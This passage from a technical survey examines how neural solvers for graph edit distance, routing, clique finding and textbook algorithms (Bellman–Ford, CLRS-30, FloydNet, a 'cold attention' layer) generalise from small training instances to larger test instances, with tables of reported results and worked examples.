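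| Collection | Median nodes | Pairs solved | Median distance | Mean error of FGWAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (molecules) | 11 | almost 100% | 10 | 1.7 |
| IMDB-BINARY (actors) | 16 | 58% | 27 | 1.5 |
| ogbg-code2 (programs) | 19 | 91% | 15 | 6.7 |
| BZR (molecules) | 35 | 46% | 20 | 9.2 |
| COX2 (molecules) | 41 | 72% | 16 | 10.5 |
| DHFR (molecules) | 42 | 48% | 28 | 13.6 |

FGWAlign is a training-free solver that, like GEDGW, uses optimal transport to compare labels and edges together. Its errors are largest in the three collections with the largest graphs, so a solver with no training size can still do worse on harder instances. Its errors are also large on the fairly small program graphs, so size is not the only factor. Relative to the typical distance, its error is smallest on IMDB-BINARY, so Cheng and colleagues may have run their size test on graphs that particularly suit this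 kind of solver.

Liu and colleagues trained 20 neural methods on each of the 11 collections and tested them on all 11. They compared the errors with those of the "best approximation", which is whichever answer from four training-free solvers is closest to the exact one for each pair of graphs. When trained and tested on the same collection, 18 of the 20 methods had a lower median error than the best approximation. None did when tested on other collections, where the best method, GMN-match, had 1.62 times the error of the best approximation.

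Nobody could use the best approximation in practice, because choosing the closest answer requires knowing the exact one. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, the error of FGWAlign alone is a median of about 1.39 times that of the best approximation across the 11 collections. A usable training-free solver is therefore still more accurate than the transferred models, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

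Success on the training collection did not predict success elsewhere. The model GEN had an average rank of 3.2 among the methods on its own collection and 12.7 on others, while GMN-emb averaged 10.2 on its own and 4.0 on others. GEDIOT ranked about 14th on average within its own collection, which is another reason not to treat it as representative of supervised methods. GraphEdX produced results for only 65 of the 110 transfers because the size of one of its layers depends on the largest graph in its training collection, which prevented it from running on many of the others.

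These transfers don't isolate the effect of size, because the collections also differ in their labels, their graph density and the typical edit distance between their graphs. Some transfers also go from large graphs to small ones. For most methods, transferring from AIDS to IMDB-BINARY raised the error much more than transferring in the other direction. The graphs in IMDB-BINARY are somewhat larger, but they are also social networks without node labels, so size may not be the reason.

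Liu and colleagues trained each method on seven collections together and tested it on five others. On those five, the resulting model did better than a typical model trained on a single collection in the large majority of cases. On the collections it was trained on, it rarely did better than a model trained on that collection alone. The improvement on the other five is not clear evidence of size generalisation either, because the training collections included BZR, whose graphs have up to 57 nodes.

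Further training on a few exact answers from the new collection also helps considerably. Liu and colleagues took models trained on seven collections and trained them further on 100 labelled pairs from a new one. This gave a lower median error than training on those 100 pairs alone for 18 of the 20 methods, and the median reduction across methods was 42.9%. With 2,000 pairs, the median reduction was only 6.2%. At 300 seconds per pair, labelling 100 pairs takes at most about eight hours of computing, provided the exact solver can finish them.

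## Routing and other optimisation problems: how the training signal affects transfer

The edit-distance comparisons change the architecture and the training method together, so they cannot isolate the effect of the training signal on transfer to larger instances. Routing experiments come closer to isolating it, because researchers have trained the same network either on solved tours or on tour length alone. But a small gap on large instances can come from the trained model, from adjusting the model on each test instance, or from a search that improves the model's output.

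### One network, two training signals

Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019), in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, trained identical networks in two ways. Each network builds a tour one city at a time by giving each unvisited city a probability of coming next. Supervised training raises the probability of the city that comes next in an optimal tour. Reinforcement learning samples a tour and compares its length with that of a tour built by an earlier version of the network. Training then makes the choices in the sampled tour more probable if that tour is shorter and less probable if it is longer.

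Each model was trained on random maps of a single size. The table gives the optimality gaps for supervised learning (SL) first, then for reinforcement learning (RL). Greedy decoding takes the most probable city at each step, while beam search keeps the 1,280 most probable partial tours.

| Trained on | Tested on | Greedy: SL / RL | Beam search: SL / RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cities | 20 | 0.4% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
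| 20 cities | 50 | 9.3% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 1.8% |
| 20 cities | 100 | 32.3% / 15.2% | 27.9% / 18.0% |
| 50 cities | 50 | 4.6% / 2.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| 50 cities | 100 | 9.7% / 5.3% | 1.8% / 2.8% |
| 100 cities | 100 | 10.6% / 4.9% | 0.4% / 2.9% |

The 20-city models give the clearest evidence that the training signal matters. With greedy decoding, they are almost equal at 20 cities, but at 100 cities the supervised model's gap is twice as large as the reinforcement-learning model's. The 50-city models are harder to interpret because the reinforcement-learning model is already better at 50 cities. Going from 50 to 100 cities multiplies its gap by 2.6 and the supervised model's by 2.1, so the reinforcement-learning model is not more robust to the change in size, although it is still more accurate at 100 cities.

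Beam search reverses the ranking of supervised and reinforcement learning in several rows of the results table. On maps of 150 to 500 cities, Joshi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did better than supervised learning with every decoding method, although no model came close to the optimum.

Apart from their use of labels, the two methods differ in the partial tours they train on and the number of maps they see. During supervised training, the network always continues from an optimal partial tour, so it gets no practice at continuing after a mistake. This hurts greedy decoding most, and larger maps give the network more chances to make mistakes. The supervised models also reused one million solved maps for 100 rounds of training, whereas the reinforcement-learning models got a million new maps in every round, so some of their advantage may come from seeing more varied maps.

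A follow-up study by Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020), *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*, supports this. They trained larger models on maps of 20 to 50 cities and tracked their optimality gaps on 100-city maps during training. The reinforcement-learning model kept improving as it trained on new maps, while the supervised model, which reused the same 1.28 million labelled maps, stopped improving.

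### Design choices that affected transfer

The follow-up study also varied how nodes combined their neighbours' states, testing each version on maps of 10 to 200 cities. The choice made no difference at the training sizes but a large difference beyond them. Taking the maximum or the mean worked well, while adding up the states did worse on large maps than a network that ignored neighbours altogether. Each city's neighbours were the nearest 20% of cities, which is 4 cities on a map of 20 and 40 on a map of 200, so a sum grows about tenfold between those sizes.

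Linking each city to 20% of the others gave better results on large maps than linking every pair. Using a fixed share keeps the number of message-passing rounds needed to cross the map roughly constant. Linking each city to a fixed number of neighbours did not improve on linking every pair. Normalisation, which rescales the states inside the network, helped when it used the statistics of the current maps, but was worse than no normalisation when it used averages stored from training.

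Building the tour city by city also transferred much better than scoring all the edges at once. But even the best network had little information about a large map as a whole when choosing the next city, because it summarised each map by averaging its node states, and these averages were almost identical for different large maps.

On 200-city problems, only the model trained on 100 cities found shorter tours than furthest insertion, a simple heuristic that repeatedly takes the city farthest from the current partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least distance. Training directly on 200 cities took almost 500 hours and still gave longer tours than the heuristic.

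### A loss built from probabilities

Reinforcement learning scores whole solutions that the network has sampled. Karalias and Loukas instead compute the expected score directly, so that training can follow its slope. If S is a random set that includes each node i independently with the network's probability pᵢ, f(S) ≥ 0 is its cost and β is the penalty for breaking a constraint, the loss is

ℓ = E[f(S)] + β · P(S breaks a constraint).

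Here ℓ is the average penalised cost of a random set, so at least one set has a penalised cost of ℓ or less. If ℓ is below β, that set is valid, because every invalid set has a penalised cost of at least β. Setting β above the largest possible f(S) ensures that every valid set has a lower penalised cost than any invalid one.

For the maximum clique problem, let w(S) be the number of edges inside S and let f(S) = γ − w(S), where the constant γ keeps the cost from going below zero. An edge lies inside S only if S includes both its ends, so the expected number of edges is the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all edges. S fails to be a clique if it contains two nodes with no edge between them. The probability of this is at most the expected number of such pairs. Replacing the probability with this upper bound gives a loss that is easy to compute:

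ℓ = γ − Σ pᵢpⱼ (over pairs with an edge) + β Σ pᵢpⱼ (over pairs without one).

Take a graph in which A, B and C form a triangle and D is joined only to C. Let γ = 4 and β = 5, and suppose the network outputs 0.8 for A and B, 0.9 for C and 0.2 for D. The four edges contribute 0.64 + 0.72 + 0.72 + 0.18 = 2.26. The pairs without an edge, A–D and B–D, contribute 0.16 each. The loss is 4 − 2.26 + 5 × 0.32 = 3.34, which is below β, so a valid clique with a cost of at most 3.34 exists.

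To find one, the algorithm decides the nodes one at a time, as for the maximum cut, starting with the most probable.

| Node | Loss if included | Loss if left out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.16 | 4.96 | include |
| A | 3.00 | 3.80 | include |
| B | 2.80 | 3.80 | include |
| D | 10.00 | 1.00 | leave out |

The result is the triangle, the largest clique. The loss before each decision is a weighted average of the losses for the two options, for instance 0.9 × 3.16 + 0.1 × 4.96 = 3.34 for C, so choosing the lower option never raises the loss. The final loss is therefore at most 3.34, too low to include a penalty of 5.

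The probabilities matter even though the algorithm makes the final decisions. If every node starts at 0.5 and the order stays the same, the algorithm includes C, leaves out A and B, and ends with only C and D. On a dataset of Twitter networks, Karalias and Loukas found cliques in one attempt that averaged 82% of the optimum with the trained network's probabilities and 51% with random ones.

The guarantee holds for a graph of any size, but only if the network achieves a low loss on that graph, and training on small graphs does not ensure this. Karalias and Loukas trained their network on artificial graphs of up to 500 nodes, designed to be hard, and tested it on new graphs of similar size and on others up to three times as large. The table compares their network with RUN-CSP, another network trained without labels, and with a greedy algorithm.

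| Method | Similar size: share of optimum | Larger graphs: share of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Karalias and Loukas's network | 79.9% | 73.5% |
| RUN-CSP | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| Greedy algorithm | 81.6% | 82.9% |

The greedy algorithm did slightly better on the larger graphs, so they were not harder for every method. The fall in the first row therefore probably reflects a failure to generalise. Training on the objective did not prevent the fall. RUN-CSP also trains without labels and had no such fall, so the absence of labels was not the cause.

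### Training a good starting point

An ordinary training loss rewards good average performance over the training graphs, but a user needs a good solution for one particular graph. Wang and Li (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Needs Meta Learning*, therefore train the network to be easy to adjust. If θ stands for the network's parameters and Gᵢ for a training graph, ordinary training minimises the sum of ℓ(θ; Gᵢ). Their method, Meta-EGN, minimises the sum of

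ℓ(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; Gᵢ); Gᵢ),

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss and α is a step size. In other words, it measures the loss on each graph after one training step on that graph. At test time, the user can take such a step on the new graph or use the network unchanged.

Wang and Li trained networks on 500-node graphs and tested them on larger ones. The network's input includes a randomly marked node, so it can make several attempts at the same graph. The table gives clique size relative to the best that the commercial solver Gurobi found in 3,000 seconds. It lists results for ordinary training first, then Meta-EGN.

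| Use of the network | 1,000 nodes | 2,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, one attempt | 64.6% / 76.9% | 67.9% / 80.8% |
| Unchanged, best of eight attempts | 91.0% / 94.1% | 94.5% / 99.6% |
| Eight attempts, then one training step | 96.3% / 97.5% | 97.1% / 101.1% |

Meta-EGN's largest advantage is in the first row, before any adjustment. Wang and Li suggest that its parameters suit new graphs better because they are less closely tied to a good solution for any one training graph. Repeated attempts then improve the results more than the training step does, and they also hide most of the difference between the two training methods. Reporting only the last row would give a very different impression of how well the unchanged networks transfer.

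A score above 100% means that Gurobi had not found the largest clique. At 5,000 nodes, Meta-EGN scored 102.9% in one attempt, which is evidence of a weak Gurobi reference as well as a good network. The scores therefore do not show that the networks improve as graphs grow.

### Physics-inspired networks and the greedy algorithm

Schuetz and colleagues train their physics-inspired networks only on the test instance, so there is no size shift, as with GEDGW. One of their main test problems is the maximum independent set, the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. Wang and Li write the loss for this problem as −Σ pᵢ over the nodes plus β Σ pᵢpⱼ over the edges.

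Wang and Li summarise a criticism of this method that Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi published in 2022. On large random graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours, the networks did worse than a simple greedy algorithm that chooses nodes by their number of remaining neighbours. Evidently, a solver can do poorly on large instances even when there is no shift in size between training and testing.

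Wang and Li, who were not involved in the original work, offer two explanations. One is that every node in such a graph has the same local pattern, so message passing cannot distinguish the nodes unless they start with different values. If all n nodes have d neighbours and the same probability p, the loss is −np + βndp²/2, which is lowest at p = 1/(βd). With d = 3 and β = 2, every node gets a probability of 1/6, so the probabilities don't show which nodes to choose. The other is that a network optimised on a single graph easily gets stuck in a poor solution, since it has learned nothing from other graphs.

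To address both problems, Wang and Li gave their networks the greedy algorithm's solution as an input and trained them on 3,000 graphs of 1,000 nodes. On graphs of up to 100,000 nodes, Meta-EGN improved on the greedy solutions by about 0.3% to 0.5% on average, while the network with ordinary training failed to improve them. A further training step on the test graph added little, so the improvement came mostly from applying the trained model unchanged to graphs up to a hundred times larger. This result does not refute the criticism, because the network still needs the greedy algorithm's solution.

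### Tours without labels, and what search can hide

Independent probabilities suit problems about sets of nodes better than routing, because a random selection of edges almost never forms a tour. Min and Gomes (2024), in *On Size and Hardness Generalization in Unsupervised Learning*, use a network that assigns cities to a ring of slots instead. If Tᵢₜ is the strength with which city i occupies slot t, the score for travelling from city i to city j is

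Hᵢⱼ = Σ Tᵢₜ Tⱼ,ₜ₊₁,

where the sum runs over all slots and the last slot leads back to the first. When each city fills exactly one slot, H describes a tour. The loss is the total distance weighted by these scores, plus a penalty if the scores into or out of a city do not sum to 1. An earlier version had one slot per city, so a model for 1,000 cities could not run on 1,001. Min and Gomes fix the number of slots and let the number of cities vary.

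Most of the tests run models trained on large maps on smaller ones, but one does the reverse. The table shows results on 1,000-city maps for models trained on three different map sizes. A local search builds the final tour from a limited number of high-scoring edges per city.

| Training size | Optimal edges among the top 5 | Gap with 5 edges | Gap with 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cities | 68.8% | 3.08% | 1.19% |
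| 1,000 cities | 93.5% | 1.56% | 1.18% |
| 2,000 cities | 94.9% | 1.41% | 1.16% |

With five edges per city, the model trained on 400-city maps misses almost a third of the optimal tour's edges, and its gap is about twice as large as the other models'. With 20 edges per city, the difference nearly disappears because even this model includes 99.96% of the optimal edges. A list of each city's 20 nearest neighbours would probably include nearly all of them too, so the result depends much more on the search than on what the network learned.

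The hardness part of the study compares four ways of scattering the training cities. Min and Gomes measure hardness by dividing the optimal tour's length by √(nA), where n is the number of cities and A is the area. Problems tend to be hardest when this ratio is near 0.78. At 1,000 cities, the ratio averages 0.75 for evenly scattered cities and 0.48 for the easiest of the four patterns. On 1,000-city maps, models trained on evenly scattered cities had a gap of 1.41%, compared with 1.58% for models trained on the easiest pattern.

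Min and Gomes conclude that harder training instances improve generalisation. However, the cities were evenly scattered in both the hardest training maps and the test maps, so the model trained on the hardest maps also had the training data that best matched the test. Separating the two explanations would require testing the models on the other patterns.

### Averaging over valid solutions

In *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank–Wolfe*, Rafiey, Xu and Karalias (2026) avoid penalties by calculating the loss only from valid solutions. "Self-supervised" here means the model trains on the objective, without solved instances. The network can output any list of numbers, and the Frank–Wolfe algorithm approximates that list by a weighted average of a few valid solutions. The loss is the average cost of these solutions, using the same weights.

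For routing, the valid solutions are spanning trees, which link all the cities without forming a loop. With three cities, any two of the three edges a, b and c form a spanning tree. If the network scores these edges 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the algorithm starts with the highest-scoring tree, {a, b}, written as 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting these numbers from the scores leaves −0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, and {a, c} has the highest total of these remainders. Moving 35% of the way towards {a, c} brings the weighted average of the two trees as close as possible to the scores, so {a, b} gets a weight of 0.65 and {a, c} gets 0.35. Further steps can add more trees. GEDGW takes the same kind of step when it moves a soft matching towards a definite one.

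The method then turns each tree into a tour with Christofides's algorithm, which pairs up the cities that have an odd number of tree edges, then follows the combined edges, skipping cities it has already visited. At test time it returns the shortest of these tours, which can't be longer than their weighted average length. The network also receives the solution to a relaxed version of the routing problem. A conventional solver computes this solution for each map, so that part of the input does not depend on the training size.

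Rafiey and colleagues compared the method with COExpander, a supervised model, and with LKH-3, a leading heuristic that improves a tour by exchanging edges.

| Solver | 100 cities | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | Time at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe method | 2.84% | 6.90% | 7.43% | 9.2 s |
| COExpander | 0.07% | 3.80% | 6.53% | 2.5 s |
| LKH-3 | 0.01% | 0.93% | 1.30% | 1.1 s |

At 500 and 1,000 cities, the Frank–Wolfe method beat the other models trained without labels, as well as DIFUSCO, a supervised diffusion model. It needs no solved maps for training, whereas the supervised models used up to 1.5 million. But LKH-3 was faster and far more accurate at every size.

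Rafiey and colleagues report that their routing models also transfer well between sizes. Another of their tests, on the quadratic assignment problem, changes both the size and the source of the instances. The goal in this problem is to place facilities so that those with heavy traffic between them are close together. Models trained on artificial instances with 32 facilities solved standard benchmark instances with 12 to 64 facilities at an average gap of 26.4%. The best earlier learned method had a gap of 26.8% and took almost eight times as long. A gap of 26% is large, but the gaps were similar above 64 facilities, so size was apparently not the main difficulty.

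A greedy algorithm was again hard to beat on the maximum coverage problem, where the task is to choose k sets that together cover as much weight as possible. When choosing 100 sets out of 1,000, the Frank–Wolfe method covered 5.8% less weight than the greedy algorithm and took twice as long.

### Local search and retraining at the target size

Local search transfers naturally to larger maps because each move changes only a few edges. The simplest version, 2-opt, replaces two edges of a tour with a shorter pair, and k-opt replaces up to k edges. A network can guide such a search by predicting which edges are worth trying. Joshi and colleagues point to NeuroLKH, which combines a graph network with the heuristic behind LKH-3 and performs well on 5,000-city maps without retraining. They also describe a method that cuts a large map into pieces of the training size, runs the network on each piece,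 and then searches over the combined predictions.

Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, combine a stronger search with further training. Their solver, ResizeCO, first learns to restore randomly hidden edges of optimal tours on small maps, so that at test time it can start with every edge hidden. It then trains on larger maps without labels. For each map, it samples several tours, shortens each with 2-opt, and makes the choices behind the shorter tours more probable. At test time, a k-opt search improves the result by following many sequences of exchanges in parallel.

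The table compares ResizeCO with a single trial of LKH-3 and with MaskCO, the diffusion solver that ResizeCO builds on. MaskCO also uses 2-opt but is not trained at the larger size. The times are for a whole test set, with each learned solver in its fastest setting.

| Sizes | ResizeCO | MaskCO | LKH-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 500 cities | 0.33% (2.6 s) | 3.99% (1 s) | 0.12% (8.6 s) |
| 500 → 1,000 cities | 0.21% (5.9 s) | 0.66% (23 s) | 0.14% (23 s) |
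| 1,000 → 10,000 cities | 2.05% (34 s) | 5.26% (3.4 min) | 0.09% (5.6 min) |

ResizeCO is useful for finding a good tour quickly, but LKH-3 is more accurate in every row. LKH-3 also does much better here than in Rafiey and colleagues' comparison, where it had a gap of 1.30% at 1,000 cities with 500 trials. The two groups must have run it under different conditions, so a learned solver can look closer to classical methods only because the classical baseline is weaker.

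ResizeCO compares better on delivery routing, where vehicles of limited capacity start and finish at a depot. The classical solver in this test was HGS, which combines a genetic algorithm with local search. On instances with 100 to 500 customers, ResizeCO had a gap of 3.18% in 14 seconds and HGS had 2.96% in 52 seconds. With 1,000 to 10,000 customers, ResizeCO had a gap of −0.10% in 50 minutes and HGS had 0.85% in 2.2 hours. The negative gap means its routes were slightly shorter than the reference routes, which had taken HGS 512 hours.

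These results are for randomly placed customers. On benchmark instances based on real places, with 7,000 to 15,000 customers, the gap was 8.64%. Training at the right size was evidently not enough for the model to perform well on a different layout of customers.

Davidovitch and colleagues also removed parts of ResizeCO one at a time and measured the gap on 500-city maps.

| Version | Gap at 500 cities |
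|---|---|
| Full method | 0.33% |
| Without the parallel k-opt search | 0.46% |
| Without the added local structure in the network | 0.52% |
| Without training on solved 100-city maps | 2.29% |
| Without label-free training at 500 cities | 2.71% |

The added local structure keeps attention on nearby cities. An ordinary transformer trained on 100-city maps lost much of this preference at 1,000 cities, while the modified one kept it. However, the modification reduced the gap far less than training at the target size did.

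The last row is the closest to zero-shot transfer, although it still includes the search. Label-free training at 500 cities cuts its gap by 88%, but also removes the difference between training and test sizes. In Joshi and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the supervised and reinforcement-learning models both trained only on small maps, and the reinforcement-learning models still transferred better from 20 cities to 100. In ResizeCO, label-free training helps because it needs no solved tours and can therefore continue on large maps. It also depends on training on small maps first, since label-free training at 500 cities alone leaves a gap of 2.29%, nearly as large as that of the model that never trained at 500 cities.

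## Networks built around the steps of an algorithm

A textbook algorithm works at every size because it repeats the same few steps, so researchers also try to build those steps into a network. They call this algorithmic alignment. A network whose operations already match the algorithm's has less to learn, so training on small instances may be enough.

### Bellman–Ford as message passing

The usual example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every node of a graph. It starts with 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else. In each round, every node v replaces its distance with

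d_v ← min (d_u + w_uv),

where u runs over v itself and its neighbours, and w_uv is the length of the edge between them (zero for v itself). After k rounds, d_v is the length of the shortest route that has at most k edges.

One round of message passing has the same form as a Bellman–Ford step if each node takes the minimum of its neighbours' messages. In the simplest such network, leaving out constant terms, node v computes c · min(a·h_u + b·w_uv), where h_u is the state of node u, w_uv is the length of the edge from u to v, and a, b and c are learned. This equals a Bellman–Ford step when ac = bc = 1. Suppose v has a current distance of 9, one neighbour has distance 3 along an edge of length 4, and another has distance 5 along an edge of length 1. With a = b = 2 and c = ½, the candidates, including v's own distance, are 18, 14 and 12, and half of the smallest is 6. Bellman–Ford also gets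 6, as the minimum of 9, 7 and 6. A network that added up its messages would have to learn to compute the minimum from examples.

### A few small graphs that determine the algorithm

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove that a low enough loss on a few small graphs guarantees correct distances on all graphs. Their network has L layers and must learn K ≤ L rounds of Bellman–Ford. Each layer applies one small function before the minimum and another after it, and these functions have m layers each. The training loss is

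average absolute error + η × (number of non-zero parameters).

The training set must include certain paths of K + 1 edges with at most two non-zero lengths, two shorter paths, and one graph that requires K rounds. Let M be the number of nodes in the training set that the sources can reach. The penalty η must be below 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)), and the loss must be within ε of its lowest possible value, where ε is smaller than η. Then on every graph with non-negative edge lengths, of any size, the network's output for each node satisfies

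(1 − Mε)d ≤ output ≤ (1 + Mε)d,

where d is the distance after K rounds. The edge lengths must also add up to less than the large number that marks unreached nodes. If M = 100 and ε = 0.0001, for example, every output is within 1% of d.

The penalty rules out the solutions that Yehudai and colleagues found, which fit all small graphs but fail on large ones. Bellman–Ford needs mL + mK + K non-zero parameters, which is 10 if K, L and m are all 2. Nerem and colleagues show that no network with fewer non-zero parameters can fit the training graphs well. A network with an eleventh non-zero parameter would have a loss at least η above the minimum, and the theorem allows only ε. The training graphs fix the values of the remaining parameters almost exactly.

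Gradient descent can't minimise a count of parameters directly, so the experiments penalised the sum of their absolute values instead. A network trained with this penalty on two rounds of Bellman–Ford had an average relative error of 0.006 on test graphs of up to 200 nodes, compared with 0.288 for one trained without it. Nerem and colleagues report that the penalised network's loss was low enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will always reach a loss that low, but anyone can check the loss afterwards.

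### Why larger inputs need more steps

The guarantee covers only K rounds. Information crosses one edge per round, so on a chain of 1,000 nodes with the source at one end, a two-round network reaches only the first two nodes after the source. Reaching the last node takes 999 rounds, which the same network can complete only if it is run repeatedly on its own output.

Running a network repeatedly can also increase its error. Nerem and colleagues ran their two-round networks three times in a row on sparse graphs of 1,000 nodes. Without the penalty, the error rose from 0.018 after one run to 0.095 after three. With it, the error rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0041.

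A network can need far fewer rounds if it keeps a state for every pair of nodes. Each round can then join a known route from a to k with one from k to b, which doubles the reach, so ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 edges. However, Mohsenvand proves that his pair-based layer cannot carry out depth-first search on every graph in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of nodes. The proof assumes that parallel computers cannot greatly speed up every polynomial-time problem (NC ≠ P), as most researchers believe.

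### CLRS-30 and the dispute over hints

The standard benchmark for this approach is CLRS-30, named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose textbook is the source of its thirty algorithms. These include algorithms for sorting, searching, shortest paths and string matching. Researchers train networks on at most 16 items and test them on 64. For many tasks, the score is the share of correct pointers, such as each node's predecessor on its shortest path. If errors were independent, a network scoring 99% would get every pointer right in only 53% of 64-node graphs.

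The benchmark also supplies hints, which for insertion sort include the current order of the items and the positions the algorithm is working on. The argument for using hints is that a network that has learned every transition can apply them for more steps on a larger input. The argument against is that hints tie the network to one sequential procedure, which may not suit its architecture, and take memory to predict.

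FloydNet keeps a state for every ordered pair of items. To update the pair (i, k), it combines the states of (i, j) and (j, k) for each intermediate item j, then takes a softmax-weighted average of the results. This design follows the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds all shortest distances by checking whether a route through j is shorter than the best known route from i to k. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) report that FloydNet averages 96.64% on the thirty algorithms of CLRS-30, compared with 82.89% for the best earlier network in their comparison. Ten of the thirty scores come from runs with hints. Mohsenvand calculates that the runs without hints average 94.81%.

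| Algorithm | 64 nodes: with / without hints | 160 nodes: with / without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Depth-first search | 100% / 75.1% | 26.4% / 60.6% |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 97.7% / 99.4% | 75.2% / 99.3% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 99.7% / 99.7% | 38.9% / 97.6% |

Hints raised the score for depth-first search at 64 nodes by 25 percentage points, but at 160 nodes the network trained without them scored higher on three of the four tasks and the same on the other. This isn't a fair test of hints, because predicting them takes so much memory that the networks with hints had only 8 layers. The networks without hints had 32 to 80 layers, and therefore more steps and more parameters. The variety of the training data also mattered. The same design averaged only 90.13% when Yu and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's fixed dataset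 instead of an unlimited supply of new examples.

FloydNet also transferred well on a travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances, where the cities do not lie on a map. It trained on up to 100 cities. On 101 to 200 cities, the best of ten attempts was optimal for 99.8% of instances, compared with 38.8% for Linkern, a strong heuristic. Many of these instances have several optimal tours. On a subset chosen to have only one, the figures were 92.6% and 15.7%. On ordinary maps, FloydNet did only about as well as Linkern. Solving 40 million instances to produce the labels took over a million processor-core hours.

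### Hints that a network ignores

Adding hints to the training loss doesn't ensure that a network follows them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS-30 network on insertion sort with hints. They then applied its output decoder, which normally produces the final answer, to the network's state after every step. For 32 of 64 test sequences, the decoded output was already fully sorted after step 4, although insertion sort never finished before step 14. The network also predicted the hints poorly. It had evidently found a shortcut to the sorted order, but the experiment doesn't show what the shortcut was.

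One remedy is to allow only a fixed set of states between steps, so that the network cannot store anything else. Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) does this and also trains with hints. According to Mylonas and Spyropoulos, it achieves perfect scores on larger inputs for several graph algorithms. However, it depends on the hints, and Mohsenvand notes that without them it labels only 79% of nodes correctly when running breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

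Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a similar network for insertion sort. It arranges the items in a chain, assigns each item one of six states, such as "the value now being inserted", and receives the result of every comparison between neighbours. It must learn when to swap two neighbours and how to update the states. After training on sequences of 16 items, it sorted every test sequence of 64 and 128 items correctly and got every intermediate state right.

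This version needed one more training signal, indicating whether the current insertion had finished. Without that signal it failed to sort any sequences, even those of 16 items, although its input contained the necessary information. The perfect scores therefore depend on how much of the algorithm the designers supplied.

### The cold attention layer

Mohsenvand's cold attention layer, published in November 2026, is trained on final answers without hints. Its design also addresses three precision failures he had identified earlier: attention that spreads too thinly, scores too coarse to separate close candidates, and states that drift.

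1. The layer holds a state of 128 numbers for every ordered pair of towns.
2. For the pair (A, B), every third town k is a candidate. One learned test checks the pair (A, k) and another checks (k, B), and each gives a yes or a no. The layer admits k only if both say yes.
3. The layer counts the admitted candidates. If they carry numbers, such as sorting keys, it keeps the best number and how many candidates tie for it.
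4. It compares two such results and passes on only two bits, which record whether the first is larger and whether they are equal.
5. It discards the pair states, rebuilds them from the original input and the bits, and begins the next loop.

Suppose the towns that give a route from A to B pass one set of tests, and the towns that give a route back pass another. If two towns pass the first set and one passes the second, the bits record that the first count is larger and that the counts are not equal. The bits would be the same for counts of 200 and 100, so the values the layer passes on do not grow with the map.

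The tie count comes from softmax. If three candidates have scores of 6, 6 and 5, the sum in the softmax formula is 2e^(6/T) + e^(5/T). As the temperature T falls towards zero, the first term dominates, and only the best score, 6, and the number of candidates that reach it, 2, matter. Keeping these two numbers gives the same comparisons as softmax at a sufficiently low temperature, with no temperature to adjust as the input grows.

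A yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, so the layer computes its answer with the exact test, but training updates the parameters as if the test were a smooth function.

This cold block uses numbers only by comparing them, so changing the numbers should not change its answers as long as the relevant comparisons stay the same. Mohsenvand checked this on 5.3 million answers and none changed. He also trained a less strict "general block", which takes numbers in directly, keeps half of its results as real numbers and carries its state from loop to loop.

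| Network | Average on CLRS-30 |
|---|---|
| FloydNet, some tasks with hints | 96.64% |
| FloydNet, no hints | 94.81% |
| General block, trained separately on each task | 97.04% |
| General block, trained on all thirty tasks at once | 97.20% |
| Cold block on 12 tasks, general block on 18 | 97.98% |
| The same mixture, as planned before any results | 94.77% |

The 97.98% is the least reliable of these figures, because Mohsenvand changed the set-up for a few tasks after seeing results. The results behind the 97.04% average are uneven. The general block beats FloydNet's published scores on 10 tasks, ties on 7 and loses on 13, including depth-first search, where it scores 73.0% and FloydNet 100%. The cold block is right on every test input for 9 of its 12 tasks. These include depth-first search, where it also made no errors on graphs of 128 nodes, using as many loops as there were nodes.

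A high score on CLRS-30 is weak evidence that a network can handle inputs that need many steps. In the benchmark's 64-node test for Bellman–Ford, the longest routes have only 4 to 7 edges. When Mohsenvand tested networks on 256-node graphs with routes of up to 244 edges, the general block's accuracy was 77.3%. Adding a cold half raised it to 94.2%, and a change that made it easier to join equal routes raised it to 98.2%. He trained only one network of each kind.

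Because the cold block rebuilds its state from bits, it can also detect when to stop. It was tested on the map of 250 towns where the general block's answers got worse with more loops. The cold block extended its routes by one road per loop and had every answer right by loop 63, the depth of the map. Its bits and route lengths stopped changing after 71 or 72 loops. The rule for adding up road lengths was built into this version rather than learned.

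### What pair states can and cannot decide

The theory also predicts which yes-or-no problems the layer can learn. One is 2-SAT, which is 3-SAT with two variables in each clause instead of three. The clause "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, so a formula is a set of implications. The formula is unsatisfiable if some variable being true implies that it is false, and vice versa. Finding such a contradiction means chaining implications, which is the same operation as joining routes.

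Mohsenvand trained three cold blocks on formulas with at most 16 variables, using only whether each formula was satisfiable as the training signal. On formulas with 500 variables, two blocks classified every test formula correctly and the third made one mistake. The hardest formulas contained contradictions 256 to 511 implications deep, compared with at most 16 in training. The blocks needed only 10 to 12 loops for these formulas, so they had learned to double the length of the implication chains they could follow with each loop.

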